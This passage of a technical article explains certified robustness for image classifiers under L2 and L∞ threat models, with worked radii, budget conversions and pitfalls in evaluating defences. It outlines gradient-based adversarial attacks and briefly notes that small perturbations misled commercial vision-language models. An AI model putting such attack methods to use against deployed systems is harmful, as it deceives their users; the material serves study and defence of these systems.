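# Certified robustness against L2 and L∞ bounded input changes: the standard threat model and its use as a test

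## The attacker, the defender and the guarantee

Certified robustness is a guarantee, backed by a mathematical proof, that small changes to a machine-learning model's input cannot change its prediction. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Someone who knows how a classifier works can usually make it return a wrong label with high confidence by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a method that protects a classifier against such pictures a defence. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no alteration below a stated size can change the label the classifier returns.

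To prove robustness, researchers must first define what counts as an alteration and how to measure its size. A threat model sets out what an attacker may do and to what end. In the one most researchers use to compare certified defences, the attacker adds a number to each pixel value of a picture, and the L2 or L∞ norm of the list of added numbers must stay within a limit. The defender receives only the altered picture.

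### Definitions

A picture consists of d values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A classifier F computes a score for each class from the d values and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest.

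An attack starts from a clean input x, an unmodified picture whose true label is y. The attacker picks a perturbation δ, a vector with d entries, and submits the attacked input x + δ. The size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, may not exceed a budget ε, and x + δ must be a valid picture, with every entry between 0 and 1. The attacker wins if F(x + δ) ≠ y, and x + δ is then called an adversarial example.

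That leaves the measure of size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of a vector, and the L∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|)

A picture can be an adversarial example under one norm and lie far outside the budget under the other, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, set up the threat model in the same way and give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, including its architecture and parameters. A proof that covers every permitted δ holds even against this attacker, because knowing the classifier only helps the attacker choose among perturbations that the proof already covers.

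The defender wants local robustness. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x when F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The points x′ within this distance make up the norm ball of radius ε around x. The definition does not involve the true label y, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog everywhere in the ball is still locally robust at x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns that a certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong.

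A certificate is a proof of local robustness at one input, and the certified radius is the radius of the ball it covers. A certifier is a procedure that issues certificates. It is sound if it certifies only inputs at which the classifier is robust, and complete if it certifies all such inputs.

Li and colleagues describe the certifier's task as an optimisation problem, which is to find, for each wrong class j, the smallest lead that the true class's score has over j's score anywhere in the ball. If this lead is positive for every j, no point in the ball gets a wrong label. A certifier that computes the smallest lead exactly is complete. One that computes only a lower bound on it is still sound, but will sometimes fail to certify a robust input. So when an incomplete certifier fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist, or the bound may be too loose.

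Exact computation is NP-complete for the usual kinds of neural network, and in practice its running time grows very quickly with network size, so certifiers for large networks are generally incomplete. Some are also not strictly sound and have a small chance, say 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not robust.

A classifier can be robust without being easy to certify, and vice versa. Brau and colleagues give the example of a heavily trained network that attackers find hard to fool but nobody can prove robust. Certificates for a simple linear classifier are easy to compute, but they are nearly useless if its margins are small.

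Researchers score a classifier by fixing ε and counting test inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that F classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at radius ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that F still classifies correctly under a fixed set of known attacks. Suppose that F labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, that known attacks defeat it on 25 of those 90, and that a sound certifier certifies 50 of them. Then between 50 and 65 pictures are safe at that radius, and the status of the remaining 15 is unknown. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound and a better certifier can raise the lower bound, until either reaches the true number.

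### From broken defences to proofs

The problem first drew attention in spam filtering, where senders tried to get past filters by obscuring tell-tale words or inserting words from ordinary mail. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, stated the problem mathematically in a form that contains most of the standard threat model. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample and searches within a maximum distance of it for the altered version that the classifier scores as least malicious. In one of their two scenarios, the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They tried the method on handwritten digits and on malware in PDF files. They argue that distance should reflect the effort the manipulation requires of the attacker, so the measure depends on the application. For spam, it might be the number of words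 changed.

Image researchers came to use distance for a different reason. Brau and colleagues recount that a second group independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that people cannot tell from a legitimate one. This definition considers whether people can notice a change instead of its drawbacks for the attacker.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then argued for the L∞ norm. Digital pictures often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not treat two pictures differently if each value differs by at most that amount, however many values differ. They also described a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value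 and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the most widely adopted attack, repeats a smaller version of this step many times and moves the result back into the norm ball whenever a step leaves it.

Defences followed quickly, but many did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full knowledge. Seven owed their apparent strength to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They disrupted the slope information that PGD follows, so the attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

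One such design cleaned the picture with a filter that has no usable slope before passing it to the classifier. Because the filter's output is nearly identical to its input, the researchers ran it as usual but treated it as doing nothing when they computed slopes. This gave them a direction good enough for the attack to follow. With this technique and similar ones, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), four of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy.

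Defences kept being broken even after testing improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost nobody in 2017 tested a new defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against that particular defence. A third of defences had such tests in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from leading conferences. Their attacks were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried, and used only well-known tools.

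Some uncertified defences do hold up. In adversarial training, the developer trains the classifier on attacked inputs. A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it at the same budget of 0.031, a result that did not refute its developers' claims. But nobody could have told from the published tests which defence would hold up, because a failed attack is weak evidence. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that none can succeed. No finite list of attacks can establish that, and neither can adversarial training, since the developer can only approximate the worst perturbation in each ball.

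Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, while a certificate gives a lower bound that holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. They derived such lower bounds for individual inputs to kernel methods and small neural networks, which they say were the first of their kind. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, say that the broken defences encouraged researchers to develop certified ones, and Mangal and colleagues present certification as the way out of a cat-and-mouse game. Attacks still succeed where no certificate exists. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial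 Examples*, misled commercial vision-language models with L∞ changes of 8/255, using techniques about a decade old.

### What each norm allows

An L2 budget limits the length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in one value or spread over many. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, which equals 36 brightness levels on a scale where 255 levels separate black from full brightness. The attacker can change only one value by 36 levels, four values by 18 levels each, 36 values by 6 levels each, or 1,296 values by one level each, because k equal changes have √k times the length of one. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the budget allows a change of 0.65 of a level in each.

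An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately rather than adding the changes up. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, but may not change any value by 9. A generous L2 budget therefore allows a bright dot on a dark background, while a small L∞ budget does not. A faint texture over the whole picture uses little of an L∞ budget but much of an L2 budget. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. They differ mostly at the square's corners, where both values have changed by the maximum amount.

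### A linear classifier, worked exactly

For a linear classifier the certified radius takes one division, and the result accounts for much of how the two norms differ. Take two classes and write the difference between their scores as s(x) = wᵀx + b, where w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. The classifier returns one class when s(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. Suppose that s(x) is positive. It is then the margin, m, and the attacked input has the score

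s(x + δ) = m + wᵀδ.

To change the prediction, the attacker has to lower wᵀδ to −m. Whether the attacker can do this depends on how far a perturbation of a given size can move that sum.

Under L∞, each entry δᵢ may have any value between −ε and ε. The attacker does the most damage by giving every entry the full size ε and the sign opposite to its weight. The sum then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries. Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fall to ε‖w‖₂, and the attacker reaches that limit by pointing δ straight against w. Setting each fall equal to the margin gives the two radii:

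L2 radius = m / ‖w‖₂

L∞ radius = m / ‖w‖₁

No perturbation below the radius changes the prediction, but some perturbation just above it does, as long as the attacked input stays within the valid pixel range. The norm of w in each denominator is the dual of the norm that limits δ. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector as the largest absolute inner product it has with any vector of norm at most 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1. For more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko divide the predicted class's lead over each rival class by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, and take the smallest result as the radius.

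Two classifiers on four input values, both with margin 1, show what is at stake.

| Weights w | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | L2 radius | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two classifiers are equally robust under L2, but under L∞ the one with evenly spread weights can withstand a perturbation only half as large. Lowering all four values by 0.25 brings its score to zero, and this perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.25. When w = (2, 0, 0, 0), only the first value affects the score, so the attacker has to lower it by 0.5 under either norm. L∞ also lets the attacker change the other three values by up to 0.5 without increasing the perturbation's size, but this doesn't affect the score.

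The penalty for spread weights is a factor of two with four inputs, and it grows with dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if n weights have average size a, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can move the score by εan, so many individually negligible changes add up to a large change in the output. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean inputs and 99% of attacked inputs at ε = 0.25. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation in the L∞ ball exactly, so no other attack within that ball could have raised the error rate above 99%.

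Random noise of the same size does far less harm, because its effects on the output cancel on average. Testing with it therefore gives little idea of what the worst δ in the ball will do. Training on it also does little to protect against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a small neural network for MNIST misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at ε = 0.25. Training on random noise of that size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

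The choice of norm also determines which linear classifier is most robust. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* states that, for linearly separable data, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the largest margin, which is equivalent to the separating classifier whose weights have the smallest dual norm. A defender therefore minimises ‖w‖₂ to prepare for L2 attacks and ‖w‖₁ to prepare for L∞ attacks. Minimising ‖w‖₁ tends to concentrate the weight on a few inputs, as in the weight vector (2, 0, 0, 0).

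The formulas leave out the requirement that x + δ be a valid picture. Let w = (2, 0, 0, 0) and b = 0.4, and let the first value of x be 0.3, which again makes the margin 1. The attacker would have to lower that value by 0.5 to bring the score to zero, but the lowest valid value is 0, where the score is still 0.4. No valid picture changes this prediction at any budget, although the formula gives a radius of 0.5. A certificate that leaves out the pixel limits is still sound, but its radius may be smaller than it could be. Hein and Andriushchenko refine their linear result for inputs between 0 and 1.

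### Converting one norm into the other

Any vector δ with d entries satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For a change δ to an input with d entries, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The left-hand inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the largest squared entry. The right-hand one holds because the sum has d terms, each no larger than that entry squared. The L2 ball of radius r therefore fits inside the L∞ ball of radius r, which fits inside the L2 ball of radius √d · r. A certificate for one norm always gives some guarantee for the other, but in high dimensions the guaranteed radius can be very small.

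A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d ≈ 55.4. An L2 certificate of radius 36/255 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of 36/255 divided by 55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level. If the attacker has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image, this L∞ guarantee covers only the clean input. The L2 guarantee still covers every image in which up to 1,296 values have changed by one level.

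In the other direction, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker make changes of L2 size up to 8/255 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. To cover the whole L∞ ball with an L2 certificate, a defender would need that radius, about twelve times 36/255. This would prove much more than the L∞ threat model requires, because the L2 ball also contains changes that the L∞ budget forbids. For example, turning one pixel from black to white in all three colours has an L2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, which is less than a quarter of 36/255.

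These conversions are the best available to someone who knows only the radius, but they may understate the true radius for a particular classifier. In the four-input example, √d = 2, so the rule converts an L2 radius of 0.5 into an L∞ radius of 0.25. This is the true L∞ radius for w = (1, 1, 1, 1) but only half the true radius for w = (2, 0, 0, 0).

### The customary budgets

The argument from 8-bit storage would justify an L∞ budget of about 1/255. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which rests on the looser claim that people do not notice the change. Researchers who certify against L∞ attacks also use 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For L2, the usual budget for deterministic certificates is 36/255. Salman and colleagues, whose certificates hold with high probability, report results at several radii, from 0.25 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 to 3.5 on ImageNet, which has much larger images.

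| Dataset | Budget | Equivalent in the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | attacker can reach an L2 size of 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | attacker can reach an L2 size of 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | guarantees L∞ up to 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.25 to 2.25 | guarantees L∞ up to 1.15/255 to 10.4/255 |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 to 3.5 | guarantees L∞ up to 0.33/255 to 2.3/255 |

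The ImageNet row assumes 224 by 224 pixel images, for which d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. The same L2 bound therefore guarantees robustness to a much smaller change per pixel on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Older papers use different units for the size of a change, so comparing their figures takes some care. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that its images are nearly pure black and white and stay readable under changes of about that size. Their ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 applied to data they had already rescaled, so it can't be compared directly with 8/255. Athalye and colleagues give L2 distance as an average per pixel, so their 0.005 is not the L2 length of the whole change.

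All these budgets limit changes that the attacker adds to individual input values. Rotating a picture by a few degrees, cropping it or covering part of it with a patch usually changes pixel values by far more than the budgets allow, even when a person still sees the same object. Rewording a sentence does not fit the form x + δ. The certificates therefore cover none of these changes.

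## Why the defender sees only the attacked input

A budget on δ limits how much the attacker can change an image. The threat model also specifies who moves first and what each side can see, and a proof for one arrangement may not hold under another.

### One query from start to finish

In the theory, each query starts with a clean input x and its true label y, drawn at random from the inputs the classifier will meet in use rather than chosen by the attacker. The attacker sees both, picks a change δ and sends x + δ. The defender receives only this input, with no sign of whether it has been altered, and either returns a label or abstains (declines to answer).

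This order of moves is built into the quantity that a robust classifier should keep small. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write it as an average over pairs (x, y) of

max L(F(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L measures the error, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The maximum sits inside the average because the attacker picks a new δ for each x. Suppose that one perturbation changes the label of picture A only, and another changes the label of picture B only. An attacker who moves after nature fools the classifier on both pictures. An attacker who had to settle on a single δ beforehand would fool it on one.

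In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the received picture, classifies each copy and returns the majority label. By convention, the defender draws this noise only after receiving x + δ. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the attacker the clean input, the weights and the whole procedure, but not the noise. The table also includes a third party, the evaluator, who measures how good a defence is.

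| | Attacker | Defender | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input x | yes | no | yes |
| True label y | yes | no | yes |
| Perturbation δ | yes, chooses it | no | yes, when running an attack |
| Attacked input x + δ | yes | yes, but cannot tell that it is attacked | yes, when running an attack |
| Model weights and procedure | yes | yes | yes |
| Noise drawn at test time | no | yes | yes |

The attacker knows the noise distribution and lacks only the particular draw. The attacker can therefore run a private copy of the defence many times and average the results to find a δ that usually works, as Croce and colleagues do when they attack randomized defences. If the attacker also knew the draw, the majority vote would become a fixed function over a known set of noisy copies, and the attacker could search for a δ that makes that one vote come out wrong. A smoothing guarantee would not cover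 such an attack, because it concerns the probability of an outcome over fresh noise.

A developer who publishes code with a fixed random seed reveals the noise that will be drawn. But if the noise is fresh for every query, the defender has no long-term secret to protect, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out. Croce and colleagues sometimes fixed the seed on purpose to test whether a defence's apparent strength came from randomness or from the rest of its design.

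### Reasons for withholding the clean input

In many deployments, nobody can give the defender a clean version of the input. Whoever uploads a file to a content filter chooses its contents, and any innocent picture they started from stays on their computer. Other attackers alter the object before anyone photographs it, so the camera records only the altered version. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and patches that make a stop sign pass for a speed limit sign.

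Mangal and colleagues also report the objection that an attacker who can apply any δ in the norm ball needs complete control over the classifier's input, which real attackers rarely have. Someone who sticks a patch on a road sign cannot set each pixel value, because the light, the distance and the camera all affect the picture. This is a fair objection to the model's assumptions about the attacker, but it does not weaken the case for withholding x, since the defender lacks a clean picture of the sign however little control the attacker has. The rule fits poorly when the defender's own camera records x and the attacker tampers with the file on its way to the classifier, because the defender had a clean version and might have protected it.

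If the defender had the clean input x, it could compute F(x) and ignore the attacked input x + δ. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly would then still label 90 correctly under attack at any budget, even if the attacker could change the whole picture. An undefended network would do as well as one trained to resist attacks.

A defence can also use x indirectly. Suppose a developer stores the clean test pictures and replaces each received picture with the nearest stored one. If the budget is less than half the distance between any two stored pictures, this always recovers x. The defence would get an excellent score on that test set but would not protect anyone who submitted a new photograph. The rule restricts only what goes into the computation, so the defender may compute anything from x + δ, including an estimate of x. Many defences do clean up the received picture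 before classifying it. Mangal and colleagues add that such cleaning alone cannot guarantee that the prediction stays the same under attack.

A deployed defence computes its output from the input it receives, possibly with noise added, and this limits the robustness it can guarantee. Suppose each input is a single number, with x = 0.30 in one class and x′ = 0.40 in another. With a budget of 0.06, an attacker can move either input to 0.35. The defender receives 0.35 in both cases and cannot tell them apart, so it will mislabel at least one. Adding noise does not solve this, because the probabilities of the two labels at 0.35 sum to at most 1. If the defender gives the first label with probability 0.7, it can give the second with probability at most 0.3. With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can reach 0.26 to 0.34 from x and 0.36 to 0.44 from x′. These ranges do not overlap, so a defender can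 label both inputs correctly.

A defender can generally protect two inputs with different labels against every permitted change only if the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Mangal and colleagues assume a separation of at least 2ε in their theorems and cite evidence that standard image datasets satisfy it. A defender who could see the original input x would not need this condition. If a published proof seems to protect both 0.30 and 0.40 at a budget of 0.06, it must have used information that a deployed system would not have.

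Researchers also want comparable scores. Li and colleagues put more than 20 certified methods through one benchmark and toolbox, and the comparison makes sense only if every method faces the same attacker and receives the same information. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that are tested by attacking them, is stricter. According to Croce and colleagues, it excludes randomized models, models that run an optimisation for each input, and models without usable gradients, because its standard attacks may give unreliable results on them. They add that these restrictions may hold back useful designs.

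Comparability is the weakest of these reasons, because any uniform rule would provide it. If researchers agreed to give every defender a small thumbnail of the original input x, the scores would be just as comparable, but a user could learn very little from them about a system that never receives thumbnails.

### The evaluator holds what the defender lacks

An evaluator works from a test set of clean pictures x with known labels y. Li and colleagues define robustness verification as an algorithm that takes the classifier, the clean input, its true label and ε, and only an evaluator can supply all four. A deployed defender can run the same algorithm, but has to centre the ball on the received input and use the label the classifier predicts in place of y.

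Mangal and colleagues distinguish certification after training from certification at inference time, when the system is in use. After training, an evaluator measures certified accuracy on labelled clean pictures. At inference time, the defender tries to certify each picture received and, if certification fails, abstains or passes the picture to a person.

Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's accuracy under attack in deployment is at least the evaluator's percentage, which is its certified accuracy on clean inputs. The attacker may follow any strategy that assigns each x a perturbation δ within the budget, possibly at random. Accuracy under attack is the probability that F(x + δ) is the true label of x + δ. The proof assumes that true labels do not change within the ball, so this is also the true label of x. The probability of a correct answer is lowest when the attacker always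 uses the worst δ for each x, and even then F classifies x + δ correctly for every x where it is correct and certified.

This result holds even if the defender has no certifier, because F answers every query. The user learns about the long-run share of answers that are correct, but not which ones are correct. A finite test set only estimates that share. If an evaluator certifies 50% of 10,000 randomly drawn pictures, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true share above 48.8% with 95% confidence.

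The certifier can be slow because the evaluator works offline. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for certifying an already trained network could need five minutes per image to reach a verdict on up to 80% of images, even for a small network. That is too slow for a defender who has to answer each query at once, so high certified accuracy does not mean that users could receive a certificate with each prediction.

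Problems arise when a claim takes its premise from the evaluator's side and its conclusion from the defender's. Patch attacks, in which the attacker may paint anything within a small region, illustrate this, though they fall outside the L2 and L∞ threat model. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for programs that label every pixel of a picture. To detect attacks, the method makes several copies of the picture, hides a different strip in each, fills the gap with a plausible reconstruction and labels the result. A pixel passes the check if it gets the same label in every copy and in the unmasked picture. The strips are wide enough that, wherever the patch is, one copy hides it completely.

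Under their theorem, a pixel that passes the check on the clean picture will, on any attacked version, either keep its label or fail the check and raise an alert. The defender can run the check only on the attacked picture. If a pixel passes there, its label matches the label from the copy that hides the patch, and that copy would have looked the same without the attack. But if the pixel would have failed on the clean picture, this label may differ from the label it would have had there. A pass on the received picture therefore does not by itself prove that the label is unchanged.

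Yatsura and colleagues certify 63% of pixels on average against a patch covering 1% of the image. An evaluator measures this average on clean images, so it would be wrong to promise users a proof for 63% of the pixels in whatever image arrives.

The same mistake is harder to spot when a defence adjusts its settings to each input. A developer might compute the amount of smoothing noise from x and then prove robustness with that amount held fixed. The proof does not cover the actual defender, who has to compute the amount from x + δ and may get a different value.

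Evaluators can also mistake clean test pictures for attacked ones. Croce and colleagues found this mistake in the tests of a defence that Kang and colleagues published in 2021. For part of their evidence, Kang and colleagues attacked an ordinary robust classifier with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and passed the resulting pictures to the new defence. But by default AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example, or when the classifier already gets the picture wrong. The ordinary classifier was hard to fool, so most of the pictures passed to the defence were clean. In Croce and colleagues' rerun on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the defence scored 60.9% on this test. When they attacked every picture, its score fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier without the defence.

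A defender may hold clean pictures, such as training data, so long as the clean version of the current query is not among them. Zargarbashi and colleagues use such pictures to reduce the computation needed for randomized smoothing, which in their experiments takes 2,000 runs of the network per picture (50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it). Before deployment, they run the full certifier on 200 to 500 clean, unlabelled pictures from the same source as future queries. For the pictures received after deployment, they replace the certifier with a faster test, which runs the network on one noisy copy and accepts the prediction if the class score exceeds a threshold. They choose the lowest threshold at which this test rarely accepts pictures that the full certifier rejected, with an extra allowance for possible attacks on future inputs.

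The proof uses x, the clean version of a query, but nobody has to see it. If an attack changes the label of x, a sound certifier cannot have certified x, so the rate of uncertified clean inputs that the substitute approves limits the rate of successful attacks that it approves. The calibration pictures can be used in place of x if they come from the same distribution as the unseen clean inputs.

The substitute gives a weaker guarantee. On average, at most a chosen share of queries (5% in most of the experiments) will be both changed by an attack and approved. On ImageNet with an L2 radius of 0.14, the substitute approved 56% of pictures, with false approvals at 2.3%, while the full certifier approved 70%.

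An average of this kind also assumes that x is drawn from the natural data distribution, not chosen by the attacker. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, false approvals made up about 12% of the approved cat and deer pictures, against 6% of approved pictures overall. An attacker who could send only cats would therefore face a weaker defence than the average suggests. A certificate that holds for each input separately does not depend on how the inputs are chosen.

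### When the defender sees more

Some defenders receive a batch of pictures, which can reveal information that no single picture does. A defence that adapts to the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify is called transductive. For example, a defender might subtract the average brightness of a batch of 50 pictures from each picture. If a camera fault brightens all 50 equally, the subtraction removes the change completely.

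Suppose the defender corrects each picture's brightness by subtracting the average brightness of its batch of 50. An attacker who controls one picture and brightens it by ε raises the average by ε/50, so the picture's corrected brightness rises by 0.98ε. An attacker who controls the whole batch can brighten the target by ε and darken the other 49 pictures by ε. The average then falls by 0.96ε, and the target's corrected brightness rises by 1.96ε, almost twice the ε possible against a defender who ignores the batch.

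The budget per picture is the same in both attacks, so a score for a batch defence means little unless it is reported with the batch size and the number of pictures the attacker controls. Croce and colleagues allow for either kind of attacker in their tests. One defence they studied, by Mao and colleagues, combines each received picture with a collection of others. Mao and colleagues reported 63.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues measured 58.4%, using smaller batches than the original. The underlying classifier alone scored 59.4%, so the extra pictures added no robustness, and each prediction took about 400 times as long.

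*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a more valuable use of a batch. The defender receives labelled training data and a set of unlabelled test inputs, which the attacker may have chosen with no norm limit, and the defender's algorithm may abstain on any of them. For families of classifiers of limited complexity, the paper proves that the algorithm makes few errors on the test inputs and seldom abstains on inputs like those in the training data. However, it may abstain on every attacked input, so a user whose picture has been tampered with may get no answer. Because the result has no ε, it cannot be listed in a table of certified accuracy at a given radius.

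Transductive defences without such proofs have been broken by later attacks, as other unproven defences often are. Several had withstood AutoAttack, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) broke them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* by searching for perturbations that work against a range of models the defender might have after adapting.

Some attacks use only the labels that the classifier returns, and need to submit many slightly different versions of one picture. A defender who keeps a record of past queries can notice the near-duplicates and block the sender. The standard attacker has the weights, computes δ on a private copy and submits only the attacked input, so the record contains nothing suspicious. An attacker without the weights can also compute δ on a similar model, though it may not work on the defender's model.

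Remembering past inputs is more useful when the defence relies on chance. Suppose a certifier based on random noise wrongly certifies a particular input 0.1% of the time. If an attacker submits that input 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one wrong certificate is about 63%. A defender who remembers the input can repeat the first answer instead of drawing new noise. Standard scores count one submission per picture, so they would not reflect this improvement. A score that reflected it would depend on how many queries and accounts the attacker has.

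Whether a second sensor helps the defender depends on whether the attacker can alter it too. Suppose that two cameras supply nearly identical views and the attacker can alter only one. The defender may not know which, but can abstain whenever the views differ by more than the cameras' own noise. If the defender knows which camera is safe, that camera effectively supplies x, and the problem disappears. If the attacker can add the same δ to both views, the defender cannot detect the change by comparing them. The two views then form one longer input, with a budget for each view or one for the whole, and the defender faces the standard problem in a larger space. Certified accuracy for the pair measures something different from certified accuracy for a single view, because the attacker's permitted changes are no longer a norm ball of radius ε around one x.

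A signed original offers the most protection for the least effort. The camera computes a signature from the file and a secret key at capture, and the defender checks it on arrival. The check fails if even one pixel value has changed. The defender therefore knows that a picture with a valid signature is the one the camera recorded, and accuracy on signed pictures equals clean accuracy at any perturbation budget. That score would reflect the strength of the signature rather than the robustness of the classifier. The signature also gives no protection against a patch stuck on a road sign, because the patch is already in the picture when the camera signs it. Harmless compression or cropping after capture also invalidates the signature.

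## What a certificate for a received input proves

Without a second sensor or a signed original, the defender has one picture and does not know whether anyone has altered it. A certifier can still prove that the prediction stays the same throughout a norm ball around that picture. The user cares about the clean input, and the proof covers it too if the attack was no larger than the ball's radius, because undoing an attack takes a change of exactly the same size.

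### The ball around the received input contains the clean one

Call the received input z. If there was an attack, z = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and if there was none, δ = 0. The distance from z back to the clean input x is

‖x − z‖ = ‖−δ‖ = ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

because a vector and its negative have the same norm. The ball of radius ε around z therefore contains x, whichever permitted δ the attacker chose. A certificate of radius ε at z proves that F(x′) = F(z) for every x′ in the ball. Since x is one of these points, F(z) = F(x).

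The defender does not need to know x or δ, or even whether an attack took place. The argument depends only on the size of δ, so it also holds against an attacker who knows how the certifier works and tries to mislead it. It still holds when every input must be a valid image, because x is a valid image too.

Suppose each input is a single number, F returns label A below 0.5 and label B from 0.5 upwards, and the budget is 0.06. If the defender receives 0.42, the clean input was between 0.36 and 0.48, and F returns A for every number in that range. If the defender receives 0.46, the clean input may have been 0.51, which F labels B, so no sound certifier can issue a certificate of radius 0.06 at 0.46.

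Mangal and colleagues build this check into the classifier. Their classifier, F⊥, returns F(z) if the certifier succeeds at radius ε, and otherwise abstains by returning ⊥. They use the symmetry argument above to prove that z is not an adversarial example whenever F⊥(z) ≠ ⊥ (Theorem 5.4).

In this theorem, an adversarial example is an input that F labels differently from its clean version, whether or not F labels the input correctly. If F mislabels the clean version, the certified label is wrong too.

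Certified labels are often wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues report both the share of pictures that randomized smoothing certifies and the share it certifies with the correct label. For a standard network on clean ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.25, these shares are 64.9% and 53.6%, so about 17% of the certified labels were wrong. For a larger vision transformer, a newer type of network, they are 79.0% and 55.2%, so about 30% were wrong. The larger network received more certificates, but a user who took each certificate to mean the label was correct would have been misled more often.

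The certified radius r also has to be at least the budget ε to rule out a successful attack within that budget. If a certifier proves a radius r at z and F(z) differs from F(x), then ‖δ‖ must be greater than r, but it can still be within the budget when r is below ε. In the example with single numbers, an attacker can change the label from A to B by moving 0.48 to 0.53. The received input 0.53 has a valid certificate of radius 0.02, but not one of radius 0.06.

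### Changes that the attacker cannot reverse

Some attackers can make a change but not its opposite. For example, someone who shines a projector at a road sign can brighten parts of it but cannot darken them. A proof that brightening the received view further leaves its label unchanged would not cover the clean view, which was darker.

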